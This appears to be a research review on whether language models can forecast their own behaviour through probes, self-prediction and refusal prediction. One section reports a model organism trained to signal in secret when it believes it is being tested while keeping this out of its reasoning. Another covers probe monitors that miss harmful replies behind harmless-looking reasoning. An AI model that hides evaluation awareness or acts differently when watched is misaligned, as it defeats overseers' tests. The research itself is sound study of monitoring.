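Models can sometimes state what they have learned if the question is easy enough. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to write insecure code, then asked it questions such as whether its code was secure or insecure. It gave the right description 85% of the time with the smallest form of fine-tuning they tried. Some of this could be guessing, because many of the questions had only two possible answers.

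Another of their models learned to steer a user into saying a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first. For some questions, it had to pick the word from a list of ten, and for others it had to give a definition or a film title. It identified the word correctly in 56% to 72% of its answers, depending on the word and the amount of fine-tuning. Training a model to avoid a word therefore doesn't always stop it from identifying that word. Agarwal's models might have done better with a list to choose from.

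A model may also have information about its own behaviour but need training to express it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained one small set of added weights, called an adapter, to make all the copies describe what they had learned, and tested it on copies with behaviours it had not been trained on. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the smallest was correct 37.7% of the time and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, 77.3%.

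Since even a very small adapter had some success, Shenoy and colleagues think it draws out information that the models already have. But the adapter also makes models with no implanted behaviour describe behaviours they don't have, often ones from the adapter's training data, so anyone who used one on Agarwal's models would still have to check the stated rule against the models' recipes.

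## Probe forecasts made before the model writes anything

In the length and recipe studies, the probes had to give a forecast for every prompt. A probe that is reliable on only half the prompts can still be useful, because an operator can accept its forecasts on those and let the model write its reply to the rest. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, by Dhananjay Ashok and Jonathan May, tests probes that work in this way. Despite its title, all the forecasts in the paper come from probes. Ashok and May never ask the model what it would do, so their evidence doesn't cover self-prediction.

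### A probe that can decline to forecast

Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to explain before it answers. One question asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone (option A) or resorb it (option B). The model's explanation opens with "Osteoclasts are cells that", which could lead to either option, and the model answers B two sentences later. Ashok and May wanted to know whether the hidden states already indicate B before the model has written anything.

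They trained a linear probe to predict the model's final answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken from layer 18 of 32. The probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. On a separate validation set, they then looked for the lowest threshold q that satisfies

(correct forecasts with confidence ≥ q) / (all forecasts with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

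For a new question, the system returns the probe's forecast if the probe's confidence is at least q. Otherwise it defers, and the model writes its explanation and answer. If no threshold reaches 90%, the system defers on every question.

Suppose, for example, that a validation set has 20 two-option questions and the probe correctly forecasts the model's answer to 15 of them.

| Threshold | Forecasts at or above it | Correct | Share correct |
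|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The lowest passing threshold in the table is 0.85. At that threshold, the system would use the probe's forecast for 11 of the 20 questions and defer on the other 9.

With so few questions, the threshold could easily pass by luck. A probe whose true accuracy at this level of confidence was 80% would still get at least 10 of 11 right about a third of the time. Real validation sets are larger, but a probe that is confident on only a few percent of prompts will still have few validation examples above its threshold.

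Ashok and May call their method conformal prediction, after a family of techniques with a proven limit on the error rate when validation and test examples are interchangeable. The proof is for a threshold set at a fixed quantile of the validation scores, and it limits errors over all prompts, including those on which the system defers. It doesn't apply to Ashok and May's threshold, which they chose because 90% of the confident forecasts on the validation set were then correct. The 90% is better understood as a target, and in one of their tasks that share fell to 84% on the test data.

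### How much computation the probes save

Ashok and May began with eight multiple-choice datasets, reducing each question to the right answer and one wrong one. Without the threshold, the probes forecast the model's answers better than chance on all eight. They were right 88% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did much worse on some other datasets, such as medical exam questions. With the threshold, they gave forecasts for 37% of the test questions on average.

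Across 27 datasets, which also cover sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking, the system used 65% fewer forward passes on average than the model did when it always wrote an explanation. The smallest reduction on any dataset was 4.7%. Accuracy rose slightly on average and fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points on any dataset.

This accuracy is measured against the correct answers to the questions, so it doesn't show how often the probe's forecasts matched the model's answers. If the model would have chosen the wrong option and the probe wrongly forecasts the correct one, the system gives the right answer. Suppose a probe makes five wrong forecasts on 100 questions, and the model would have answered three of those five correctly and two incorrectly. The system loses three right answers and gains two, so its accuracy falls by only one point. Ashok and May found that the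 probes tended to be wrong on the same questions as the model.

The savings also don't show how much the hidden states add beyond the wording of the input. More than half of the datasets concern sentiment, topic or toxicity, where individual words often indicate the answer, and the study includes no text-only predictor. A simple text classifier might have saved nearly as much computation on those datasets. The multiple-choice results are harder to explain this way, because word counts are little help in answering questions such as what osteoclasts do.

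To test the probes on unfamiliar prompts, Ashok and May held out one multiple-choice or sentiment dataset at a time, then trained the probe and set its threshold on the other datasets for the same task. The average saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, more than the worst loss in the main test. On OpenBookQA, a held-out set of science questions, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. So the probes carry over to similar tasks, but a threshold set on one dataset may not give the same error rate on another.

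Other tests suggest that the method isn't limited to one model. Similar probes worked on Mistral 7B and on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and they improved as the Llama models grew from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. The position of the hidden state mattered much more than the number of examples. On a reading-comprehension dataset, probes that used tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped near the end of the prompt. Yet the early probes were, if anything, slightly more confident than the later ones, so a probe's confidence means little until it has been checked against outcomes.

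### Format errors, low confidence and wrong answers

Ashok and May used the same method to forecast refusals, format errors and low-confidence answers. For format errors, they asked the model to answer general questions either in exactly three numbered points or in JSON, a format that programs can read. The JSON errors were harder to forecast. The probe was confident enough to make a forecast on at least 8% of prompts in two of the three datasets, and on none in the third. Accuracy on the JSON task fell to 84%. If the model usually follows the format, even 90% accuracy could be no better than always predicting that it will.

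The probes had the most difficulty forecasting low-confidence answers. In one version of the task, the model wrote "confident" or "unsure" along with its answer, and the probe had to forecast which. This is the model's only self-report in the study, and it serves as the label for the probe to predict. The other version used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words of its answer. Ashok and May kept only the quarter of answers with the highest perplexity and the quarter with the lowest, which should have made the task easier. In both versions, the probes typically gave forecasts for only about 4% of prompts. Those forecasts were mostly right, but an operator who wanted warnings of unsure answers would have to run the model on the other 96%.

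The method's accuracy was close to chance when it predicted whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can use only knowledge that the hidden states already encode clearly, and that spotting an error takes knowledge the model lacks. If a question has two options, for example, anyone who could forecast both the model's answer and whether it was wrong would always know the right answer, and so would outperform the model.

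That argument rules out perfect forecasts of error, but a probe could still beat chance by telling hard questions from easy ones. Dong and colleagues' probes had some success forecasting which hard questions a model would get wrong, so the failure may be specific to these datasets or to this kind of probe.

The evidence that longer replies are harder to forecast is weak. The correlation between output length and whether the probe was right was −0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The explanations were also fairly short, as the osteoclast example shows. Ashok and May point out that if an explanation influences the answer at all, the prompt alone can't always determine the answer. This should matter more for models that reason at length.

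### Following a forecast through the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final reply. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could forecast a harmful reply or a wrong answer to a maths problem. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes take in both the prompt and the chain of thought, so the model has already written a good deal by the final forecast.

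These probes are much larger than Ashok and May's. Each combines 12 to 14 layers and has between 46 and 86 million parameters. For a single layer, the forecast after token t is

p_t = sigmoid(w·u_t + b), where u_t = max over i ≤ t of φ(h_i).

Here h_i is the hidden state at token i, and φ is a small neural network that turns it into a list of features. Max pooling takes the maximum of each feature separately, so u_t holds the highest value each feature has reached so far. Calculating p_t at every token gives a curve, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a probe trajectory. A second classifier then makes a forecast from properties of the curve, such as its final value, its largest fall and how often it crosses its mean.

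Probes that used only the last token did much worse, with an AUROC for harmful replies of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for max pooling, averaged over all models and types of training data. A single-token probe's forecast changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that pooling is necessary, which seems to conflict with Ashok and May's success with a single token.

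The training data explain part of the difference. Most of the probes were trained on existing safety datasets, in one case on conversations inserted into a template that ends "The above content is", but tested at the end of a model's reasoning, where the text looks quite different. With template training, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the last token and 0.92 for max pooling. Training on the models' own reasoning and replies raised these figures to 0.86 and 0.96, which roughly halved the gap. Ashok and May always trained and tested their probes at the same point in a prompt with the same layout, which is the easiest case for a single reading.

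Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested the template-trained probes on new data. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models. They trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Aegis is a different safety dataset.

| Forecaster | WildGuardMix test prompts | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's final reading | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Trajectory classifier trained on WildGuardMix | 0.96 | 0.82 |
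| Trajectory classifier trained on Aegis | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The probe's final reading lost most of its predictive value on Aegis, where its AUROC for Gemma 4 12B was 0.31, well below chance. The trajectory classifier was much more robust, but the shape of the curve may not fully explain why. The classifier was trained on labels of what each model actually did, whereas the probe's labels came from the original dataset. On WildGuardMix, max-pooled probes trained on the models' actual replies matched the trajectory classifier's score of 0.96 without any trajectory features. Using those probes on Aegis would be a fairer test.

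Errors in maths were harder to forecast. The final reading scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on competition problems (MATH) and between 0.31 and 0.76 on grade-school problems (GSM8K). When the trajectory classifier was trained on one set and tested on the other, it didn't improve on the probe for any of the five Llama and Qwen models. For one model, faulty labels were part of the difficulty, because the marking program often rejected its answers for their formatting.

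The maths forecasts came close to their best after only 5% of the reasoning, while forecasts of harm kept improving as the model wrote more. An operator can't use the 5% figure directly, because nobody knows how long a chain of thought will be until it ends. When the reasoning was measured in tokens instead, forecasts of harm levelled off first, after about 1,000 tokens, while the maths forecasts were still improving at 4,000.

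One reason to use probes on a reasoning model is that its reasoning can look harmless when its reply is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found this in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless replies, the probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases.

The study doesn't test self-prediction, although one comparison comes close. Three language models read the chains of thought and judged whether the final reply would be harmful. One of the judges, Qwen3-8B, was also among the seven models under test. It scored 0.81 on its own reasoning, about the same as on the reasoning of the other Qwen and Llama models, while the two larger judges scored 0.83 on Qwen3-8B's reasoning. These scores show no sign that Qwen3-8B had an advantage in judging itself. But the instructions didn't identify the reasoning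 as its own, and it saw neither the original prompt nor any labelled examples, whereas the probe had both when it scored 0.95 for the same model.

### A concealed response to being tested

Models sometimes recognise that a prompt is a test, and they may then behave differently from how they would with a real user. If a model no longer mentions this in its reasoning, a probe might still detect it, but researchers have no labels to check the probe against. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model that provides such labels. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give some property in order to study it.)

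They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identified it as a member of the family, the model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The rate was 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and 5.0% on the harmful requests of HarmBench. Adding a statement that the model was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, while adding a statement that it was not brought the rate below 1% on every dataset. The sign therefore tracks whether the model believes it is being evaluated, but without such a statement the model uses it mainly when answering exam-like questions.

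The probes had a harder task than Ashok and May's, because none of them learned from examples of the behaviour they had to forecast. Donnelly and colleagues built all ten on the original Qwen model, which had never learned to use the sign. Four of the ten came from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The direction for such a probe is

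d = mean hidden state on evaluation prompts − mean hidden state on deployment prompts,

scaled to length 1, and the score for a new prompt is d·h. The other six learned from passages in which the original model's reasoning mentioned being tested.

The probes did best just before the reasoning began. The table compares the best probe's AUROC at that point with the AUROC of a direction built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the last two datasets consist mostly of harmful requests with hints that they might be tests.

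| Dataset | Best probe | Contrast direction |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The probe did fairly well on two of the four datasets and no better than chance on the other two, so the median of 0.661 doesn't describe its performance on any of them. The BBH result is also weak evidence about evaluation awareness, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. This leaves WildChat as the only good evidence for the probe. Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions as a control, and the 95th percentile of the control scores had a median of 0.692 across the datasets, which is higher than the best probe's median.

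All four contrast directions did worse than chance on WildChat. Yet when Donnelly and colleagues added the direction in the table to the model's hidden states, the sign appeared in 37.5% of WildChat replies instead of 14.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. Ma and Rui had found the reverse with rhymes, where probes could forecast a word from hidden states that the model didn't seem to use. One possible explanation for Donnelly and colleagues' result is that the direction represents an explicit statement about being evaluated, which the model acts on when researchers insert it, while an exam-like question affects the hidden states in some other way.

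Two other methods did about as well as the best probe. One translates hidden states into the words they make more probable, and its best version reached a median of 0.717. The other puts a hidden state into a specially trained copy of the original model and asks the copy whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. Its best median was 0.632. This second method isn't self-prediction, because the copy answers about a vector taken from another model.

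The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. A probe trained on examples of the sign itself might have forecast it well, as Ashok and May's probes did for the behaviours they learned. But a developer who suspects silent evaluation awareness in an ordinary model has no such examples and would have to train on a substitute, as Donnelly and colleagues did.

They didn't get their labels by asking the model, because its answer in a separate conversation wouldn't show whether it had recognised the original prompt as a test. They cite UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The share that the model mentioned without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions.

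This is a good objection to using the model's answer as a label, but it doesn't rule out using it as a forecast. Donnelly and colleagues asked their model 26 general questions, and its answers showed that it was aware of the rule about the sign. Agarwal's models could rarely state their rule, but they had to infer it from recipes, whereas Donnelly's model had read documents that stated it. Nobody asked Donnelly's model to apply the rule to individual prompts, for example by forecasting whether its reply to a given WildChat prompt would contain the sign.

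## Forecasting refusals

Gondil asked four models to forecast their own refusals, and their forecasts were usually right. But a rule based only on how harmful each request was would have been right about as often as one of the models. Probes have also forecast refusals well, though in separate studies with other models and requests.

### Asking models whether they will refuse

Gondil's 300 requests cover topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and fall into five levels of harm: 50 are clearly safe, 50 edgy but benign, 100 borderline, 50 likely harmful and 50 clearly harmful. Each request comes in three wordings, for 900 prompts per model. The table shows the results, with the last column calculated from the other percentages.

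| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Forecasts at top confidence | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c both come from the same two rates. Let H be the hit rate, the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted refusal. Then

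d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusal, and a positive c that it leans towards predicting compliance.

A forecaster can have a high d′ and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and predicts its refusals with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Since z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 3.17, close to the Claude models' scores, and c is −0.74. The model correctly predicts 99 refusals, but it also predicts refusal for 180 of the 900 requests it answers. Its accuracy is 81.9%, lower than the 90% it would get by always predicting compliance. With the same d′ and no bias towards predicting either outcome (c = 0), both error rates would be about 5.7% and the accuracy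 94.3%.

Llama's results look much like this example. It predicted refusal for 31% of the prompts from requests it answered in all three wordings. Its published d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of only about 22%, so the figures don't quite agree. If the true rate is 31% and the hit rate is as published, d′ would still be high, but closer to 3.0 than to the published 3.29.

The bias also explains the improvement in accuracy from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and three misses. Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate, although its d′ was slightly lower. Gondil suggests that newer models have more explicit representations of their safety policies, but we would then expect d′ to rise.

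The ranking of the models also depends on whether partial refusals count as refusals, as they do in the table. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%, while Llama's stays at 79.7%.

### Confidence and borderline requests

Gondil's proposal to send low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would work well for Sonnet 4.5. The model made about 39 errors in 900 forecasts. If an operator accepted only the forecasts with the top confidence rating (5 out of 5), about 770 would remain, 13 of them wrong. The reviewer would get the other 130 or so, which contain two thirds of the errors.

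For GPT-5.2, the same filter raises accuracy by less than a point, because the model made 80% of its errors with top confidence. For Llama, the filter lowers accuracy. Llama's most confident forecasts were right 76.3% of the time and its less confident ones about 94%, so the operator would keep the worse forecasts and have someone check the better ones. An operator therefore has to check a model's confidence ratings against its actual refusals before relying on them, just as Ashok and May had to calibrate their probes.

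All four models did much worse on requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others, with accuracies between 56% and 79%. These figures need a different baseline from the overall scores, because each request had three wordings and an inconsistent model either refused one and answered two or the reverse. A forecaster that knew the more common outcome for each request and always predicted it would be right two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69% on the two kinds of inconsistent request, and Llama 56% and 67%, so neither did clearly better than this. The Claude models scored between 75% and 79%, so their forecasts followed some of the differences between wordings.

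The small number of wordings also undermines one of Gondil's conclusions. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and infers that models are rarely uncertain about whether to refuse. But a request with three replies can only have a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it can't fall in that range. Repeating each request many times in the same words would show how often the refusal rate is near 50%, and would separate the effect of rewording from randomness in the replies.

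### A rule that knows only the harm level

Gondil argues that accurate self-prediction suggests safety training creates representations of harmfulness that the model can consult. An outsider can also judge how harmful a request is by reading it. The published refusal rates make it possible to estimate how well that judgement alone would predict refusals.

Gondil reports that the model refused 0.3% of borderline prompts (level 3) and 57% of likely harmful ones (level 4). Suppose it refused nothing at levels 1 and 2 and everything at level 5. The rule is to forecast compliance at levels 1 to 3 and refusal at levels 4 and 5.

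| Level | Prompts | Refusal rate | Forecast | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 300 | 0% (assumed) | Comply | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.3% | Comply | 1 |
| 4 | 150 | 57% | Refuse | about 64 |
| 5 | 150 | 100% (assumed) | Refuse | 0 |

The rule makes about 65 errors in 900 forecasts, an accuracy of 93%. Always forecasting compliance would score 74%. The rule's d′ would be about 3.9, higher than any of the four models', but only five refusals at levels 1 and 2 would lower it to about 3.3. Setting the cut-off between levels 3 and 4 makes use of the known refusal rates, but this gives the rule only a small advantage. Moving the cut-off up a level, so that the rule forecasts refusal only for clearly harmful requests, still gives an accuracy of 90%.

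Gondil doesn't say which model the two refusal rates describe. They fit the published scores of the Claude models but not those of GPT-5.2, which imply that it refused about 40% of the prompts. Sonnet 4 made 63 errors, about as many as the rule. Sonnet 4.5 made 39, so its forecasts probably reflect something that a five-level label misses. That could still be the wording, since two requests at the same level can be for very different things.

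If the rates are Sonnet 4's, its self-prediction was less accurate than the rule at harm level 3 and more accurate at level 4. At level 3, Sonnet 4 was wrong on 9.0% of prompts, or 27, while always forecasting compliance would have been wrong once. At level 4, it was wrong on 20.7%, or 31, compared with the rule's 64. An operator could use Sonnet 4's forecast at level 4 and the rule at the other levels, which would leave about 32 errors and raise the accuracy to 96%. The accuracy would be lower on new requests, because the combination was chosen using these same results.

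High accuracy on these requests therefore isn't evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the self-report tests they studied, where a linear probe on the input embeddings (the word vectors before the model processes them) matched the model's own performance. Gondil's models also rated each request for harm, so a useful check would be to forecast each model's refusals from its own ratings, then from a different model's. If the other model's ratings predicted refusals as well, self-prediction would have no advantage over reading the request.

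Refusals are not always this easy to forecast from text. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained BERT, a small language model, on 10,000 provocative questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether ChatGPT refused them. BERT then forecast refusals of other questions from the same source with 75.9% accuracy. ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, but the choice of questions probably matters too. A third of Gondil's prompts are either clearly safe, or edgy but benign, and a sixth are clearly harmful, so half of the test should be easy for any forecaster.

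### Stated policies are poor forecasts

Models often state rules for refusing requests that they don't follow, unlike Agarwal's models, which avoided certain ingredients but could rarely state the rule. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their policy on each of 45 kinds of harmful request, including whether they made exceptions and whether a fictional or professional setting would matter. Mittal then turned each policy into predictions and compared them with the models' replies to harmful prompts.

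The average agreement was 0.25 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Llama's stated policy was to refuse without exception in 80% of the categories. The model refused 56% of the harmful prompts in their original form and 19% of the reworded versions. o4-mini refused 94% of the originals and 75% of the reworded versions, but in 29% of the categories it gave no policy clear enough to test.

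These scores are much lower than Gondil's, partly because of how Mittal turned policies into predictions. Mittal predicted refusal on the main set of harmful prompts whether a model claimed to always refuse, to make exceptions or to adapt to the setting. All the recorded violations came from that set. The score there mostly measures how often a model refuses, and a model that accurately described its exceptions would get little credit for it. Even so, Llama's claim that it always refuses was clearly wrong. Asking a model about a specific request is a better way to find out what it will do with that request than asking for its general policy.

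Models also seem bad at inventing requests they would refuse. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), asking Claude Opus 5 to write such requests produced far fewer usable ones than generating requests from a few examples and then testing them. This task is harder than Gondil's because the model has to find a request near the limit of what it will answer before judging it.

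Training a model to forecast its refusals requires enough examples of both outcomes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain how different system prompts would affect whether they refused. Changes from compliance to refusal were so rare in the training data that the trained model never learned to predict one. A forecaster like this could still have high accuracy because such changes are rare, but it would miss the cases an operator most wants to know about.

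### Probes for refusals

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* forecasts refusals of malicious requests and unanswerable questions, again with probes that give a forecast only when they are confident enough. Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and tested it on WildJailbreak, which mixes malicious and harmless prompts. For unanswerable questions, they showed the model examples of how to reason about a question and decline if nobody could answer it, and tested it on SelfAware and KnownUnknown, which both mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The probes gave forecasts for 83% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, 44% in SelfAware and 15% in KnownUnknown. More than 90% of those forecasts were right in each dataset.

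The WildJailbreak figures look similar to those for Sonnet 4.5, whose confident forecasts covered 85% of prompts and were right 98.3% of the time, but the models, prompts and definitions of refusal all differ, so we can learn little about the two methods from the similarity. The instruction also makes Ashok and May's task easier to solve without hidden states. A model that follows it will refuse the malicious requests and answer the harmless ones, so a probe that only recognises malicious requests would forecast its behaviour well. Ashok and May have no text-only predictor to rule out this possibility.

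Kazei compares probes with text-only predictors, and for some models, using the hidden states made the predictions much more accurate. The table shows how accurately a probe and the best text-only predictor forecast refusals of factual questions. ConfabQA is Kazei's own question set. PopQA has questions about people and things of varying fame, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

| Model and questions | Base rate | Text only | Probe | Difference in points |
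|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 50% | 66.0% | 84.5% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 50% | 64.8% | 90.2% | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ConfabQA | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ConfabQA | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ConfabQA | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 |

For PopQA and TriviaQA, Kazei drew samples in which Llama had refused exactly half the questions. The ConfabQA rows leave out correct answers, so the task is to predict whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. Llama's small margin there is within the noise, but there was also little to predict, because when Llama failed on a question about events after its training data ended, it refused 97.5% of the time. A date in the question was almost enough to predict a refusal.

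The PopQA and TriviaQA results are the strongest evidence so far that hidden states contain information about refusals beyond a simple reading of the prompt. Choosing the best of 29 layers can inflate the margin by about a point, but the margins are 18 and 25 points. A bigger concern is that the text-only predictors are weak, and Kazei says they probably underestimate what a general text classifier could do. Llama may refuse partly because it doesn't recognise a name. A word-count classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't learn which names are obscure, but another language model might be able to identify them without that training. The labels could also be better, because the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B graded Llama's answers.

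A probe on the last token of the prompt may forecast how a reply begins better than whether the model completes a refusal. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly. Every reply then began like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals in the end, and the others went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had the same effect. Gondil's partial refusals cause a similar problem for self-prediction, since a model that correctly predicts its opening "I can't" may still be wrong about the rest of the reply.

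Results for factual questions may not carry over to harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that models represent refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to safety as separate directions in their hidden states. Adding either direction made a model refuse more often, but which one was added also affected the reason it gave. A probe trained on admissions of ignorance might therefore miss some safety refusals.

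### Recognising a refusal after the fact

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two methods on refusals. It tests a 4-billion-parameter cybersecurity model with an added classifier head, a small trained component that reads the model's hidden states. Unlike an ordinary probe, the head can answer different questions, because the prompt supplies the question and its possible answers. The head scores each answer without generating text. In the test, the model refused 81% of 300 aggressive cybersecurity requests and 13% of 300 benign ones.

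The head recognised refusals in completed replies with 96.5% accuracy. When Mayoral-Vilches asked the model whether its own reply was a refusal, it was right only 76.5% of the time. It missed 48.9% of the refusals, and these made up nearly all its errors. Many replies declined one thing and offered another, so the model may have been using a narrower definition of refusal. A much larger model, given the same replies and question, was right 94.5% of the time.

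But both the head and the model could read the finished reply, so this comparison measures recognition rather than forecasting. Recognition is usually much easier. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, BERT identified completed refusals with 96.5% accuracy, about 20 points higher than when it forecast them. A model that overlooks a refusal in its own finished reply might still forecast refusals well, particularly if harmfulness predicts refusal well.

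Mayoral-Vilches tested whether the head could forecast refusals from the prompt alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.932. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of benign prompts, it caught 68.8% of the refusals. Knowing only whether a request came from the aggressive or the benign group would give an AUROC of about 0.84, so the head forecasts better than that label alone. However, it forecast the refusals of the original model, before the cybersecurity training, almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.923. Although the two models are closely related, this suggests that the head relies mostly on features of the request that influence both. Mayoral-Vilches didn't ask the model to forecast its own refusals, so the head's accuracy can't be compared with the model's self-prediction.

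### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that trains a probe on a model's refusals and asks the same model to forecast them for the same requests. Researchers could run one with Gondil's data. Llama 3.1 405B has open weights, so they could record its hidden states on the 900 prompts and train a probe on the refusals. All three wordings of a request would have to be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them, or the probe could do well by memorising the request. The same training data could set the cut-off for Llama's self-predictions. Both forecasts would then have to beat predictions based on the harm level and those of a text classifier.

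Reasoning models would make the test harder for both methods. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that in four open models, the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. Fixing the reasoning made the outcome vary much less from one run to the next. In models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could decide between refusal and compliance. Neither a probe on the prompt nor a self-prediction has access to the first sentence the model will happen to write. For these models, a better target would be the share of refusals over many replies to the same request.

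## Models trained to predict themselves and each other

The models in the studies of reply length, recipes and refusals forecast their own behaviour without being trained to do so. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B) on examples of its own behaviour, then compared its self-predictions with those of a second model trained on the same examples. This comparison has since become the standard test of whether a language model has privileged access to its own behaviour. Three of the four models predicted themselves clearly better than the second model did, but the paper's fuller results suggest that the second model was a weaker comparison than it seems.

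### Practice at self-prediction

When prompted for the country that comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, for example, the model replies "Togo". In the training example built from this prompt, the model has to name the second character of the response it would give, and the correct answer is "o". The reply "Togo" never appears in the training data, and without written reasoning the model has to choose a country and find the letter within a single forward pass.

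Binder and colleagues collected about 30,000 such examples for each model from six sets of prompts: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, choices about wealth, choices about power, and school science questions. They tested the models on six other sets, including sequences of animals, the openings of stories, and choices between short-term and long-term gain. Memorising how it continues sequences of countries would do little to help a model predict how it continues sequences of animals.

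On the new prompts, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Some of this gain came from following instructions better rather than from self-knowledge. On about half of the hypothetical questions, the untrained models either refused to answer or answered in the wrong form, and Binder and colleagues counted these responses as errors. The trained models almost always complied.

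The averages also combine very different questions. After training, GPT-4o was right 92.3% of the time about whether its answer would be among certain options, and 86.8% of the time about whether it would take a given ethical stance. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets a fairly high score. It predicted the second character of its reply with 49.8% accuracy. Its accuracy on the third word was 8.8%, no better than always giving the most common third word.

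### The cross-prediction test

Binder and colleagues created an outsider for each model by training GPT-4o on the examples of Llama's behaviour and Llama on the examples of GPT-4o's. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the behaviour of the two self-trained models on the new prompts.

| Forecaster | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
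| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

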